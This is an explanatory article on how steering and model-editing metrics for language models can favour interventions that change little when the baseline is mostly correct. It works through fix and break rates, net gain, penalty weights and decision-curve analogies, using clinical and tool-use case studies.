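# How steering metrics can reward doing nothing when outcomes are imbalanced

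## What steering metrics compare, and what an unchanged model scores

Steering and model editing are two ways to change how a large language model behaves without retraining it from scratch. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, at one layer. It normally leaves the weights (the parameters learned in training) unchanged, though some steering methods change them slightly or act on the output instead.

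Im and Li (2025) describe the usual way to build a steering vector in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Researchers pair a question with two answers, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing its opposite, then run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer. The average difference over many such pairs is the steering vector v. During generation, they replace each activation h at that layer with h + v, scaling v by a multiplier to set the strength. A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the behaviour. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) built such a vector from moments when a reasoning model rated its confidence in an answer high or low. Adding it partway through the reasoning shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens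 on average across three models.

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question while its other answers stay the same. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the question of where Watts Humphrey works. The edit should change the model's answer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, without changing its answer for anyone else who works at the Illinois institute. Researchers use "efficacy" for success on the chosen question and "specificity" for leaving other answers unchanged. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) apply both terms to steering, where efficacy is whether the intervention changed the target property and specificity is whether it left everything else unchanged.

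A medical example shows why both corrected answers and newly wrong ones matter. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tests models that read hospital discharge summaries and answer whether the patient has a given disease. In its opening case, the summary documents type 2 diabetes and several insulin prescriptions, yet the model's answer changes from yes to no when only the word for the patient's gender changes. The method raises the score of the answer token "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount, or the reverse, but only where the model's layer-by-layer preference suggests that a correction will help. A push toward "Yes" can restore the missed diagnosis, but it can also turn a correct "No" into a wrong "Yes" for a patient without diabetes.

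### The before-and-after table

To score an intervention, researchers ask the model the same questions twice, once without the intervention (the baseline) and once with it, and mark both sets of answers. Each question then falls into one of four cells.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | right to right: answer kept | right to wrong: a break |
| **Wrong before** | wrong to right: a fix | wrong to wrong: error left in place |

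All the measures that Sakib and colleagues report come from this table. The fix rate is fixes divided by all baseline errors (the bottom row), and the break rate is breaks divided by all baseline-correct answers (the top row). Net gain is fixes minus breaks, and dividing it by the number of questions gives the change in accuracy. A no-op is an intervention that changes no answers, and a near no-op changes very few.

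On yes/no questions, a wrong answer can only change to the right one, so a table with no fixes and no breaks means that no answers changed. With more than two options, steering can also change one wrong answer to another. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that must choose among four actions: calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly or declining. A model that wrongly declined may wrongly call a tool after steering. This change falls in the wrong-to-wrong cell along with wrong answers that stayed the same, so Li and Li record which action each changed decision switched to. One of their interventions, on the model Qwen2.5-7B, corrected 92 decisions and spoiled 13, a net gain of 79.

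The metrics also depend on how "right" is defined. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which tests a small model under the guidance of a larger one, counts a problem as right if any of eight sampled attempts is right. By that rule, 152 of 400 problems moved from wrong to right. When answers are sampled at random, even an unchanged model will show a few fixes and breaks between two runs, so a no-op has exactly zero of each only if answers do not vary by chance. When a question has no correct answer, as with a moral dilemma, "right" means the answer that shows the target behaviour.

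### Three kinds of imbalance

Class imbalance, a large difference in size between the groups being scored, can appear in this table in several distinct ways.

The most obvious is between baseline-right and baseline-wrong answers. A competent model gets most questions right, which leaves a steering method few errors to repair and many good answers to damage. The clinical records are a case in point. On the same set of answers, Sakib and colleagues report a fix rate of 17.7 per cent, a break rate of 1.3 per cent and a net gain of 201 for their own method; for a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, the figures are 35.7 per cent, 47.5 per cent and −6,206. Writing E for baseline errors and R for baseline-right answers gives two equations:

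0.177E − 0.013R = 201

0.357E − 0.475R = −6,206

E is roughly 2,200 and R is roughly 14,700, so each percentage point of break rate makes about 147 correct answers wrong, while each percentage point of fix rate corrects about 22 wrong answers.

Imbalance between the answer classes can distort accuracy whether the baseline was good or bad. If "yes" is the correct answer to 900 questions out of 1,000, a push strong enough to make the model always answer "yes" yields 90 per cent accuracy, even though the model gets every "no" question wrong. That model's informedness, the rate of hits in one class minus the rate of false alarms in the other, is zero. The direction of the push also matters. Sakib and colleagues added the same strong push to every record, and it made 4,015 right answers wrong when it pointed toward "Yes" and 1,581 when it pointed toward "No". The main flip tests in *Post-Hoc Reasoning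 in Chain of Thought* (2026) separate the classes by applying a push toward "no" only to questions that the model had correctly answered "yes", and a push toward "yes" only to correct "no" answers.

Steering scores also depend on the balance between target questions and control questions, which check for changes the intervention was meant to leave alone (off-target effects). In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) steered models toward and away from honesty on 1,360 moral dilemmas and added 40 controls, such as sums and questions about a favourite colour. With numbers this uneven, the choice between counting flips and comparing rates is easy to overlook but can decide which method wins. If a score pools raw counts, an intervention can flip all 40 controls and make up for it with 41 good flips among the dilemmas. If the score compares rates, one flipped control weighs as much as 34 flipped dilemmas,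 because each control is 2.5 per cent of its set and each dilemma is only 0.07 per cent.

### A running example

Suppose the unsteered model answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. Intervention A changes nothing. Intervention B fixes two wrong answers and breaks no correct ones. Intervention C fixes 40 wrong answers and breaks 45 correct ones.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 900 | 900 | 855 |
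| Right to wrong (breaks) | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong to right (fixes) | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong to wrong | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Accuracy after | 90.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Fix rate | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Break rate | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Net gain | 0 | +2 | −5 |

B has the highest accuracy although it fixes only 2 of the 100 errors. C fixes 40 but has the lowest accuracy, lower even than that of an intervention that does nothing.

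Suppose the two interventions keep the same fix and break rates, but the baseline now gets 500 questions right and 500 wrong. C fixes 200 answers and breaks 25, a net gain of 175 that raises accuracy from 50.0 to 67.5 per cent. B fixes ten and raises accuracy to 51.0 per cent. C lost accuracy on the original set because the baseline had nine right answers for every wrong one. To produce a gain there, C's fix rate had to be more than nine times its break rate, and it was only eight times as large.

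The 500/500 figures for C assume constant rates, but real rates vary. Among the 16 diseases that Sakib and colleagues tested, a single configuration of their method fixed 39.3 per cent of errors for diabetes and 4.0 per cent for venous insufficiency, with break rates of 0.2 and 5.4 per cent respectively. The figures for C therefore should not be read as a forecast for a new dataset.

Accuracy is the right measure in some settings. A hospital whose cases came in exactly the 900/100 mix, and which considered every mistake equally bad, would be right to reject C, because it would end up with five more wrong answers than before. If new mistakes are worse than old ones, the case against C is stronger. But B's first place isn't evidence that B is precise. Two fixes and no breaks could come from a precise vector that changes very few answers or from one too weak to have much effect, and accuracy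 can't distinguish between them.

### Level scores and change scores

A score can describe the model after the intervention or the difference the intervention made. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, defines both for accuracy. ACC is the share of questions on which the steered model picks the target option, and ΔACC is ACC minus the unsteered model's share. In the running example, A gets 90.0 on ACC and zero on ΔACC. The share of right answers preserved favours inaction even more, with A and B both scoring 100 per cent and C scoring 95.

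A level score is hard to interpret without the unsteered model's score. Im and Li compare four ways of computing a steering vector on two-option questions, using accuracy after steering and the average probability of the target answer. On questions about refusal, the averaged-difference vector reaches 90 per cent accuracy, and the other three reach 64, 66 and 80. All four start from the same model, so the ranking among them is sound. But Im and Li's table has no column for the unsteered model, so readers cannot tell whether 90 is a large gain or a small one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, had already warned that measurement without a baseline can mislead. They argued that the change that matters is on samples where the baseline does not already show the behaviour, which is the bottom row of this report's table.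 Their own metric averages the shift in likelihood over the samples where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour is weakest. Steering that changes nothing scores zero on this metric, however well the model behaved to begin with.

Some model-editing papers also report scores for the unedited model, and these can be surprisingly good. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with another language model as judge. On specificity alone, the unedited model ranked second of four, scoring 44.4 against the editors' 44.6, 42.1 and 41.0. On efficacy it scored 34.0, presumably because it already gave some of the target answers or something the judge would accept, while the editors scored between 56.6 and 84.4.

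An unedited model's specificity score depends on how evaluators define specificity. Liu and colleagues define it as the similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit, so an unedited model scores perfectly by construction. The more common practice is to compare the edited model's answers with reference answers in a dataset, and there an unedited model can score very low. Liu and colleagues ran the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 specificity questions from a widely used dataset. Only about a third of its replies agreed in substance with the reference answers, and even within that third the strict token-by-token match was 0.5 per cent. The unedited model had lost no knowledge, so a low specificity score under this practice may reflect the dataset more than the edit.

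Subtracting the baseline removes that ambiguity and gives an unchanged model a score of zero, but how good zero is depends on what is being measured. For side effects, zero is close to the best possible score, since a method can beat it only by accidentally improving the model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods and subtracts the steered model's score from the baseline's, so a positive number means damage. Goyal and Daumé subtract the other way round, but a method that does nothing scores zero under either convention and looks flawless. Yang and colleagues guard against this by plotting side effects against how strongly the target concept appears in the responses, so an inert method sits in the corner with no damage and no effect. On that plot, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt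 without also doing more damage.

An unchanged model has a net gain of zero, which can be higher than the score of a method that fixes some errors. On the full set of clinical records, the three prompting strategies that Sakib and colleagues compared with their own method scored −83, −126 and −6,206. An unchanged model would have beaten all three, including a prompt that fixed 20.5 per cent of the errors. Only their own method, at +201, would have beaten the unchanged model. On the roughly 70 per cent of records left after some were set aside for training, a standard steering vector at its best setting scored +3. It fixed 2.0 per cent of errors and broke 0.3 per cent of right answers, which makes it a real example close to intervention B.

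The same researchers also tried a crude correction, a constant push toward "Yes" or "No" on every record, at four strengths in each direction. All eight pushes lost more answers than they gained, with net gains ranging from −36 for the weakest push toward "No" to −2,817 for the strongest push toward "Yes". When the researchers selected the strength by net gain, they ended up with no push at all.

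## Net gain: subtracting breaks from fixes

Intervention C had a negative net gain because the baseline had nine right answers for every wrong one. Simple algebra gives the size of this disadvantage for any baseline.

### The break-even ratio

Take N questions, and let e be the share that the unsteered model gets wrong, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The model starts with eN errors, and the intervention corrects a fraction f of them. It also starts with (1 − e)N right answers, and the intervention spoils a fraction b of those. Subtracting breaks from fixes and dividing by N gives

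change in accuracy = e·f − (1 − e)·b

For intervention C in the running example, that is 0.1 × 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005, a loss of half a percentage point. An intervention that breaks anything at all gains accuracy only if

f/b > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the baseline gives for each wrong one, and it rises quickly as the baseline improves.

| Baseline error share e | f/b must exceed | Fix rate to beat if b is 1% | Fix rate to beat if b is 5% |
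|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 49% | out of reach |

With 2 per cent errors, an intervention that breaks 5 per cent of right answers would lose accuracy even if it fixed every error.

The same condition appears in work on other kinds of intervention. Liu and Meng use it in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* to decide when a model should keep revising its own answers. *HalluPrism* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, adds the corollary that once baseline accuracy is above 50 per cent, cutting the break rate by one percentage point helps more than raising the fix rate by one. At 90 per cent accuracy, it helps nine times as much.

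In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) asked Llama 3.2 to solve 500 arithmetic problems, then to solve them again after reading a worked solution by another model, Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 errors (39.5 per cent) but broke 114 of its 419 right answers (27.2 per cent), so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. The fix rate was about 1.5 times the break rate, but at that baseline it needed to be about 5.2 times the break rate to keep accuracy from falling. If Llama had started with only 173 right answers, as many as Mistral got on its own, the same two rates would have produced a net gain of about 80.

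### Penalty weights on breaks

An evaluator who thinks a new mistake is worse than an old one can multiply breaks by a penalty weight k, so that the score becomes fixes minus k times breaks. The break-even condition becomes

f/b > k(1 − e)/e

With 10 per cent baseline errors, the ratio to beat is 9 at k = 1, 27 at k = 3 and 81 at k = 9. A no-op scores zero at every k, while the score of any intervention that breaks something falls as k rises. In the running example, B scores +2 at every k. C scores 40 − 45k, so it beats a no-op only if k is below 0.89 and B only if k is below 0.84.

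On yes/no questions, the penalty k also corresponds to a probability threshold. Changing an answer that has probability p of being wrong adds p to the expected score and subtracts k(1 − p), so the change raises the expected score only when p is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 per cent when k is 1, 75 per cent when k is 3, and 90 per cent when k is 9. An evaluator may find it easier to pick the threshold than to pick k directly.

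### Trajectory-Guided Steering

The clinical study by Sakib and colleagues is the most complete published example of ranking steering methods by net gain. It covers 16 diseases, with between 243 and 598 discharge summaries for each. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads each summary twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman, and both answers count.

Their method, Trajectory-Guided Steering, also runs the model twice for each answer. On the first run, which generates no text, the researchers pass each layer's activations through the model's own final output step (the logit lens) to measure how strongly that layer leans toward "Yes" or "No". They then compare the last layer with an early one, around the point where the model first seems to settle on an answer. If both layers lean the same way and the lean has grown by more than a set threshold, the second run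 pushes the model toward that answer. If both lean toward "Yes" but the lean has grown little, the second run pushes toward "No". The method leaves all other answers unchanged, including those where the two layers disagree. The size of the push is the early lean multiplied by a strength, α.

Pushing a model toward the answer it already leans toward can fix errors, because the model doesn't always write that answer. In most errors of this kind, the lean was right and the written answer was wrong. On the disease records, the method reinforced the lean for 47 per cent of documents, opposed it for 13 per cent and left 40 per cent alone, so the overall break rate is lower than the rate among exposed answers.

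The researchers compared this with three prompts and two activation methods. The "clinical" prompt told the model to rely strictly on documented findings, the "objective" prompt asked it to be objective and evidence-based, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a steering vector at one layer for every record. FairSteer adds one only when a small trained classifier detects signs of bias in the activations. Both activation methods need pairs of records that differ only in the biasing feature, so the researchers set aside 30 per cent of the documents to train them. These are all the published results, with a last column that divides fix rate by break rate:

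| Method | Records scored | Net gain | Fix rate | Break rate | f/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | all | +201 | 17.7% | 1.3% | 13.6 |
| Clinical prompt | all | −126 | 12.9% | 2.8% | 4.6 |
| Objective prompt | all | −83 | 20.5% | 3.6% | 5.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | all | −6,206 | 35.7% | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering, tuned on the other 30% | about 70% | +146 | 17.7% | 1.2% | 14.8 |
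| CAA | about 70% | +3 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 6.7 |
| FairSteer | about 70% | +19 | 11.0% | 1.5% | 7.3 |

Sakib and colleagues do not give the totals, so the earlier estimate of roughly 2,200 wrong and 14,700 right answers is derived. Another of their tables lists 8,598 documents, which at two answers each makes 17,196 answers, close to the estimate's total of about 16,900. With 17,196 as the total, the number of right answers is closer to 15,000 and the break-even ratio is about 6.7.

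That ratio explains the sign of every net gain in the table. Trajectory-Guided Steering exceeds it by a factor of two, FairSteer is just above it, CAA is almost exactly equal to it, and all three prompts are below it.

The objective prompt ranks below CAA although its fix rate is ten times as high. The prompt corrected about 450 answers and spoiled about 530. CAA corrected about 30 and spoiled slightly fewer, so it changed only about 60 of nearly 12,000 answers. The two rows cover different subsets, so the gap of 86 between them is inexact. Scaling the prompt's loss down to 70 per cent of the records gives about −58, which still ranks it below CAA.

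Whether a ratio of 5.7 produces a net gain depends on how many baseline answers are wrong. Sakib and colleagues also ran their method, with the same settings, on questions about whether patients met the criteria for clinical trials. It fixed 6.6 per cent of errors and broke 1.2 per cent of right answers, a ratio of 5.5, for a net gain of 51. The objective prompt had a slightly higher ratio on the disease records but a net loss of 83. By the same kind of derivation, about 24 per cent of baseline answers were wrong on the trial questions, against 13 per cent on the disease records.

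### Tuning by net gain

Researchers also use scores like this to decide how hard to steer. For CAA and FairSteer, Sakib and colleagues tried a range of settings on the test records themselves and reported the best. Some of the best setting's apparent advantage is luck, so CAA's +3 is probably too high. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of how much building and testing a model on the same data can inflate its score. A model built from 20 columns of random numbers, on 500 patients of whom a tenth have the disease, will typically score about 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

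The results for Trajectory-Guided Steering at increasing strengths help explain why the winning CAA setting does so little, which test-set tuning doesn't explain. In the table below, the first three results columns are published. The last four are calculations of net gain per 1,000 answers, assuming the same fix and break rates but a different share of errors in the baseline.

| Strength α | Fix rate | Break rate | Net gain | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.02 |
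|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 0.5% | +114 | +41 | +13 | +4 | −3 |
| 0.50 | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 | +82 | +25 | +6 | −9 |
| 0.75 | 24.5% | 2.5% | +174 | +110 | +29 | +2 | −20 |
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 4.3% | +21 | +127 | +25 | −9 | −36 |

Raising the strength from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 6.8 points to the fix rate and 1.2 points to the break rate. That ratio of 5.7 to one is below the 6.7 needed to raise net gain on these records, so net gain peaks at 0.50. A researcher tuning by net gain would choose the strongest setting if the baseline were wrong half the time, 0.75 if it were wrong 20 per cent of the time, and 0.50 if it were wrong 10 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, every setting breaks more than it fixes, so the best choice is to switch the method off. If "off" is not among the options, the researcher ends up with the weakest setting and may report it as the method's best performance.

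The constant push, which Sakib and colleagues ran as a control, is a real case of tuning down to nothing. These are its results in full:

| Strength | Toward "Yes": fixes / breaks / net | Toward "No": fixes / breaks / net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 219 / 274 / −55 | 80 / 116 / −36 |
| 0.25 | 431 / 580 / −149 | 307 / 430 / −123 |
| 0.50 | 798 / 1,382 / −584 | 505 / 842 / −337 |
| 1.00 | 1,198 / 4,015 / −2,817 | 706 / 1,581 / −875 |

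The researchers still chose no push when they selected the strength on the separate 30 per cent split, so leakage from the test data was not the cause. No push was also the correct choice for accuracy. In the control, a constant push of 0.25 toward "Yes" corrected 431 errors, slightly more than the roughly 390 corrected by Trajectory-Guided Steering, but it broke 580 right answers, compared with about 190. A general shift toward one answer can't account for that difference, which counts in favour of the trajectory method.

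Their own method still produces a net gain when they tune it properly. Choosing the strength and threshold on the 30 per cent split gave the settings they had already reported, and so the same +146 as in the table of results. They repeated this with 200 random splits on each of two other datasets, one of drug use in patients' social histories and one of biomedical research questions. Every split produced a net gain, averaging +28 and +21 respectively.

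Weaker steering can give a worse net result than stronger steering. On the drug-use notes, a strength of 0.25 netted −32 and 0.50 netted −3, while 1.00 netted between +21 and +42 depending on the threshold. Reusing the 0.50 that worked on the disease records would have been slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

### What a single total can hide

The net gain of +201 answers combines a gain of 307 across 11 diseases with a loss of 106 across five others. Diabetes and hypertension together contribute 152. The table shows five of the 16 diseases, with baseline errors calculated from the published rates and document counts.

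| Disease | Net gain | Fix rate | Break rate | Baseline errors (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | +77 | 39.3% | 0.2% | about 200 of 1,130 |
| Hypertension | +75 | 27.3% | 0.7% | about 290 of 1,060 |
| Gout | +12 | 21.0% | 0.1% | about 60 of 1,190 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | −20 | 5.1% | 3.4% | about 200 of 1,100 |
| Venous insufficiency | −39 | 4.0% | 5.4% | about 190 of 1,050 |

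Sakib and colleagues attribute the spread to how common errors are, with large gains where the model made many mistakes and small gains or losses where it made few. The derived counts support this only in part. Venous insufficiency has almost as many errors as diabetes, and both need a ratio of about 4.6 to break even. The method had a net loss on venous insufficiency because it made too many correct answers wrong, and imbalance contributed little. A separate measure, the share of documents whose answer changed with the patient's gender, also worsened for venous insufficiency, rising from 30.2 to 33.8 per cent. Across all diseases it fell from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent, which a method that did nothing could not achieve.

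The net gain also doesn't show how many answers changed. When the researchers reworded every sentence of the prompt, their method's net gain rose from +201 to +234. The fix rate rose to 35.0 per cent and the break rate to 3.2 per cent. Fixes went from roughly 390 to 710 and breaks from roughly 190 to 480, so about twice as many answers changed while the net gain rose by only 33.

The same thing happens when the net gain is near zero. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested steering on 512 synthetic reasoning problems and found that it improved some answers and worsened others, with no consistent gain in correctness. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. The interventions clearly affected the model, since they also changed how long its reasoning ran and whether its arithmetic expressions were readable.

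A reader who has only the accuracies before and after can sometimes work out a range for the number of fixes and breaks. Reitich took an earlier result in which GPT-4, asked to check its own work, went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. That is a net loss of eight, so there were eight more breaks than fixes. GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong answers, which puts the number of breaks between 8 and 17.

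### The case for net gain

The hospital in the earlier example would be right to reject C, and net gain suits any similar decision about whether to switch on an intervention, provided the test questions resemble the ones the model will face and all mistakes are equally serious.

Reitich tested a decision rule based on predicted net gain. He estimated fix and break rates on two sets of arithmetic problems, then used them to predict how Mistral's solutions would affect Llama's accuracy on a third set at each of five levels of problem complexity. The rule was to show Llama the solutions only where the predicted net gain was positive. No prediction was positive, so Llama saw none of the solutions and kept an average accuracy of 84.9 per cent instead of falling to 64.9. Reitich describes this as "correct suppression of a harmful operation" and does not claim that the rule can distinguish good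 cases from bad. In his 500-problem example, Llama's fix rate was higher than its break rate, so a score that weighted the two rates equally would have been positive.

The defence is weaker when the question is which intervention deserves more research. Ranking by net gain would discard the constant push on the answer scores, but Trajectory-Guided Steering uses the same kind of push and achieves a gain through its rule for when to push and in which direction. When Sakib and colleagues removed that rule and applied the correction to every document, the break rate among correct "Yes" answers rose from 0.1 to 6.4 per cent. They give no net gain for this version, so its overall effect on accuracy is unknown. An intervention with many fixes and too many breaks may deserve more research than one with two fixes and no breaks, because it might only need a better rule for when to apply it.

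### Harm ratios in medicine

Medical statisticians have a well-developed way of comparing an action with doing nothing. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed it for models that predict disease. They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because that threshold reveals how the patient weighs a missed disease against needless treatment. If the threshold is p, then

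net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / number of patients

Treating nobody produces no true positives and no false positives, so "treat none" has a net benefit of zero, just as a no-op has a net gain of zero. Analysts plot net benefit across a range of thresholds, with "treat all" and "treat none" as lines on the same graph. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a test has to do better than both to justify its use.

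Unlike net gain, net benefit gives harm an explicit weight. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses the example of 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker would send 72 of them for biopsy and find 22 of the cancers. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. With that weight, biopsying everyone scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 and using the marker scores 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so the marker is slightly worse. If the doctor would do only five biopsies to find one cancer, a threshold of 20 per cent, the marker scores higher.

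If a needless biopsy were as bad as a missed cancer, biopsying everyone would score −50, the marker would score −28, and biopsying nobody would score highest, at zero. Biopsying nobody also has the highest accuracy of the three, 75 per cent, but misses every cancer. Plain net gain also treats the two errors as equally bad. On yes/no diagnoses, net gain divided by the number of questions equals the change in net benefit at a threshold of 50 per cent. Doctors seldom use a threshold that high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses an ovarian cancer model for which clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. A 5 per cent threshold means counting a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as unnecessary major surgery, and a 40 per cent threshold means counting it as 1.5 times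 as bad.

Steering researchers could borrow this approach by treating a baseline error as the disease and a changed answer as the treatment. Net benefit then becomes e·f − k(1 − e)·b, the penalised score from earlier, and they would report it for several values of k. For the methods that Sakib and colleagues scored on the same 70 per cent of records, the derived counts give roughly these results:

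| Penalty k | Trajectory-Guided Steering | FairSteer | CAA | Unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +210 | +95 | +17 | 0 |
| 1 | +146 | +19 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | +20 | −130 | −25 | 0 |
| 3 | −110 | −280 | −50 | 0 |

Trajectory-Guided Steering beats the unchanged model as long as a break counts for less than about two fixes. If a break counts for more than about 2.4 fixes, it also falls behind CAA, which changed almost nothing. When a break counts for three fixes, the unchanged model scores highest, and the other three rank in order of how few answers they broke.

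A small net gain can also disappear once analysts include a penalty for acting. In classical decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest net benefit, however small the margin, but Vickers and colleagues allow analysts to subtract a penalty for performing a test such as a scan. CAA's net gain was three answers in nearly 12,000, so a penalty of more than one four-thousandth of a corrected answer per record would erase it.

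The other way to borrow the method is to keep the medical categories and weight each break by the kind of mistake it caused. Trajectory-Guided Steering broke only 0.1 per cent of correct "Yes" answers, so nearly all of its roughly 190 breaks on the full set of records spoiled a correct "No" for a patient without the disease. Suppose that a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If all 390 fixes corrected missed diagnoses, steering gained the equivalent of about 370 true positives, and if they all corrected false alarms, it gained about 20. Either way it beats an unchanged model, although a flat penalty of 3 on every break would have ranked it below one.

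## Which answers the damage rate is divided by

Trajectory-Guided Steering did not intervene on 40 per cent of the clinical records, so it could not break those answers, but they still count in the denominator of its break rate. A method that fires on only a few inputs can therefore have a very low break rate even if it breaks a large share of the answers on those inputs.

Take the running example, with 900 right answers, and suppose that a selective intervention fires on 18 of them and breaks nine. Its break rate is 9/900, or 1 per cent, although it spoiled half of the right answers it touched. The two figures need separate names:

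overall break rate = breaks / all baseline-correct answers

exposed break rate = breaks / baseline-correct answers on which the intervention fired

An intervention can only break answers it acts on, so both damage rates count the same breaks. The exposed rate is higher by the ratio of all correct answers to exposed correct answers, which here is 900/18 = 50.

The overall rate is the exposed rate multiplied by the share of right answers that the intervention touches. Developers can lower the overall rate by making the intervention gentler or by intervening less often. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) presents a method that lets users limit false interventions, meaning those that weren't needed. A limit of 5 per cent also keeps the overall break rate at or below 5 per cent, however destructive each intervention is.

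A no-op never fires, so its overall break rate is zero and its exposed break rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Li and Li, whose audit of tool-using models is the most detailed study of this problem, record such a result as "vacuous" rather than as evidence of safety.

### How the SAKIKO audit works

The SAKIKO audit covers models that must choose what to do before they use a tool such as a flight search. Most of its questions come from *When2Call*, a benchmark by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025). Each of the 3,652 test questions offers the four actions described earlier. Calling a tool is right for 1,295 questions, declining for another 1,295, and asking for missing information for 1,062. Answering directly is never right, because every question needs live data, a database or some other tool. The models that Ross and colleagues tested often called tools when they should not have. Llama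 3.1 8B chose a tool call for 67 per cent of the questions that came with no tools.

Li and Li sort errors into channels. A channel is a pair of actions, the correct one and the one the model took instead, such as "should decline, calls a tool". For each channel they compute a steering vector and train a router, a small linear classifier that estimates from the activations at one layer whether the model is making that error. If the router's score passes a threshold, the model runs again with the vector added at an earlier layer; otherwise the original decision stands.

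In the strictest tests, the threshold is the lowest setting at which at least half of the flagged decisions in the development data are real errors of that channel. Up to half of the flagged decisions can therefore be something else, including correct ones. The audit then sorts the results into five outcomes.

| Before steering | After steering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the channel | Same wrong action | Error left in place |
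| Error in the channel | Right action | Arrival |
| Error in the channel | A different wrong action | Sideways move |
| Right and exposed | Same right action | Kept |
| Right and exposed | Any other action | Break |

Two scores come from the first three rows. The target-hit rate is arrivals divided by the sum of arrivals and sideways moves, so it covers only the errors that changed. The target gain is arrivals minus sideways moves, divided by all errors in the channel.

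### A net gain of 55 that broke half of what it touched

On Phi-3.5-mini, the router fired on 293 decisions, of which 200 were errors and 93 were right. Steering corrected 107 of the errors and broke 52 of the right decisions, for a net gain of 55. The overall break rate, which divides by all the decisions that were right before steering, is 52/264, or 19.7 per cent. The exposed break rate, which divides by only those the router fired on, is 52/93, or 55.9 per cent.

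The net gain was still positive because the unsteered model was wrong slightly more than half the time, which puts the break-even ratio just below one. A stricter router would not have solved the problem. With the threshold raised to 0.9, steering still broke more than half of the exposed decisions, and the router was about as confident about the decisions that broke as about those that survived. Across five runs, some with retuned settings, the net gain stayed between 53 and 67 while the number of breaks ranged from 16 to 52, so the net gain alone would not have shown how much the damage varied.

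Qwen2.5-7B looks much better, with 92 fixes and 13 breaks. The surviving records contain only totals, which don't show how many right decisions the router exposed but do set an upper limit. The intervention acted on 202 decisions and fixed 92 errors, so at most 110 of those decisions were right beforehand. Its exposed break rate was therefore at least 13 out of 110, or about 12 per cent.

### No breaks, but only six exposed decisions

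Li and Li tested three other models under stricter rules. They fixed every setting before opening the test questions and studied only one type of error, in which the model calls a tool when it should decline. Qwen3-8B, which gave the best result, made 87 of these errors, and the router caught 72. Steering moved 38 to the right action and 14 to another wrong one, and left 20 unchanged. It also fixed two errors of other types. Steering broke none of the 211 right decisions, but the router had applied it to only six of them.

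A count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If steering breaks a share p of right decisions, the chance of seeing no breaks in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the damage rate is 1.4 per cent for 0 breaks in 211 and 39.3 per cent for 0 in 6. If steering broke 39 per cent of the correct decisions it touches, it would still break none of the six about one time in 20.

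Surgeons have the same difficulty with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using 3 divided by the sample size as the upper bound on the risk when the sample is above about 30. They applied this to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

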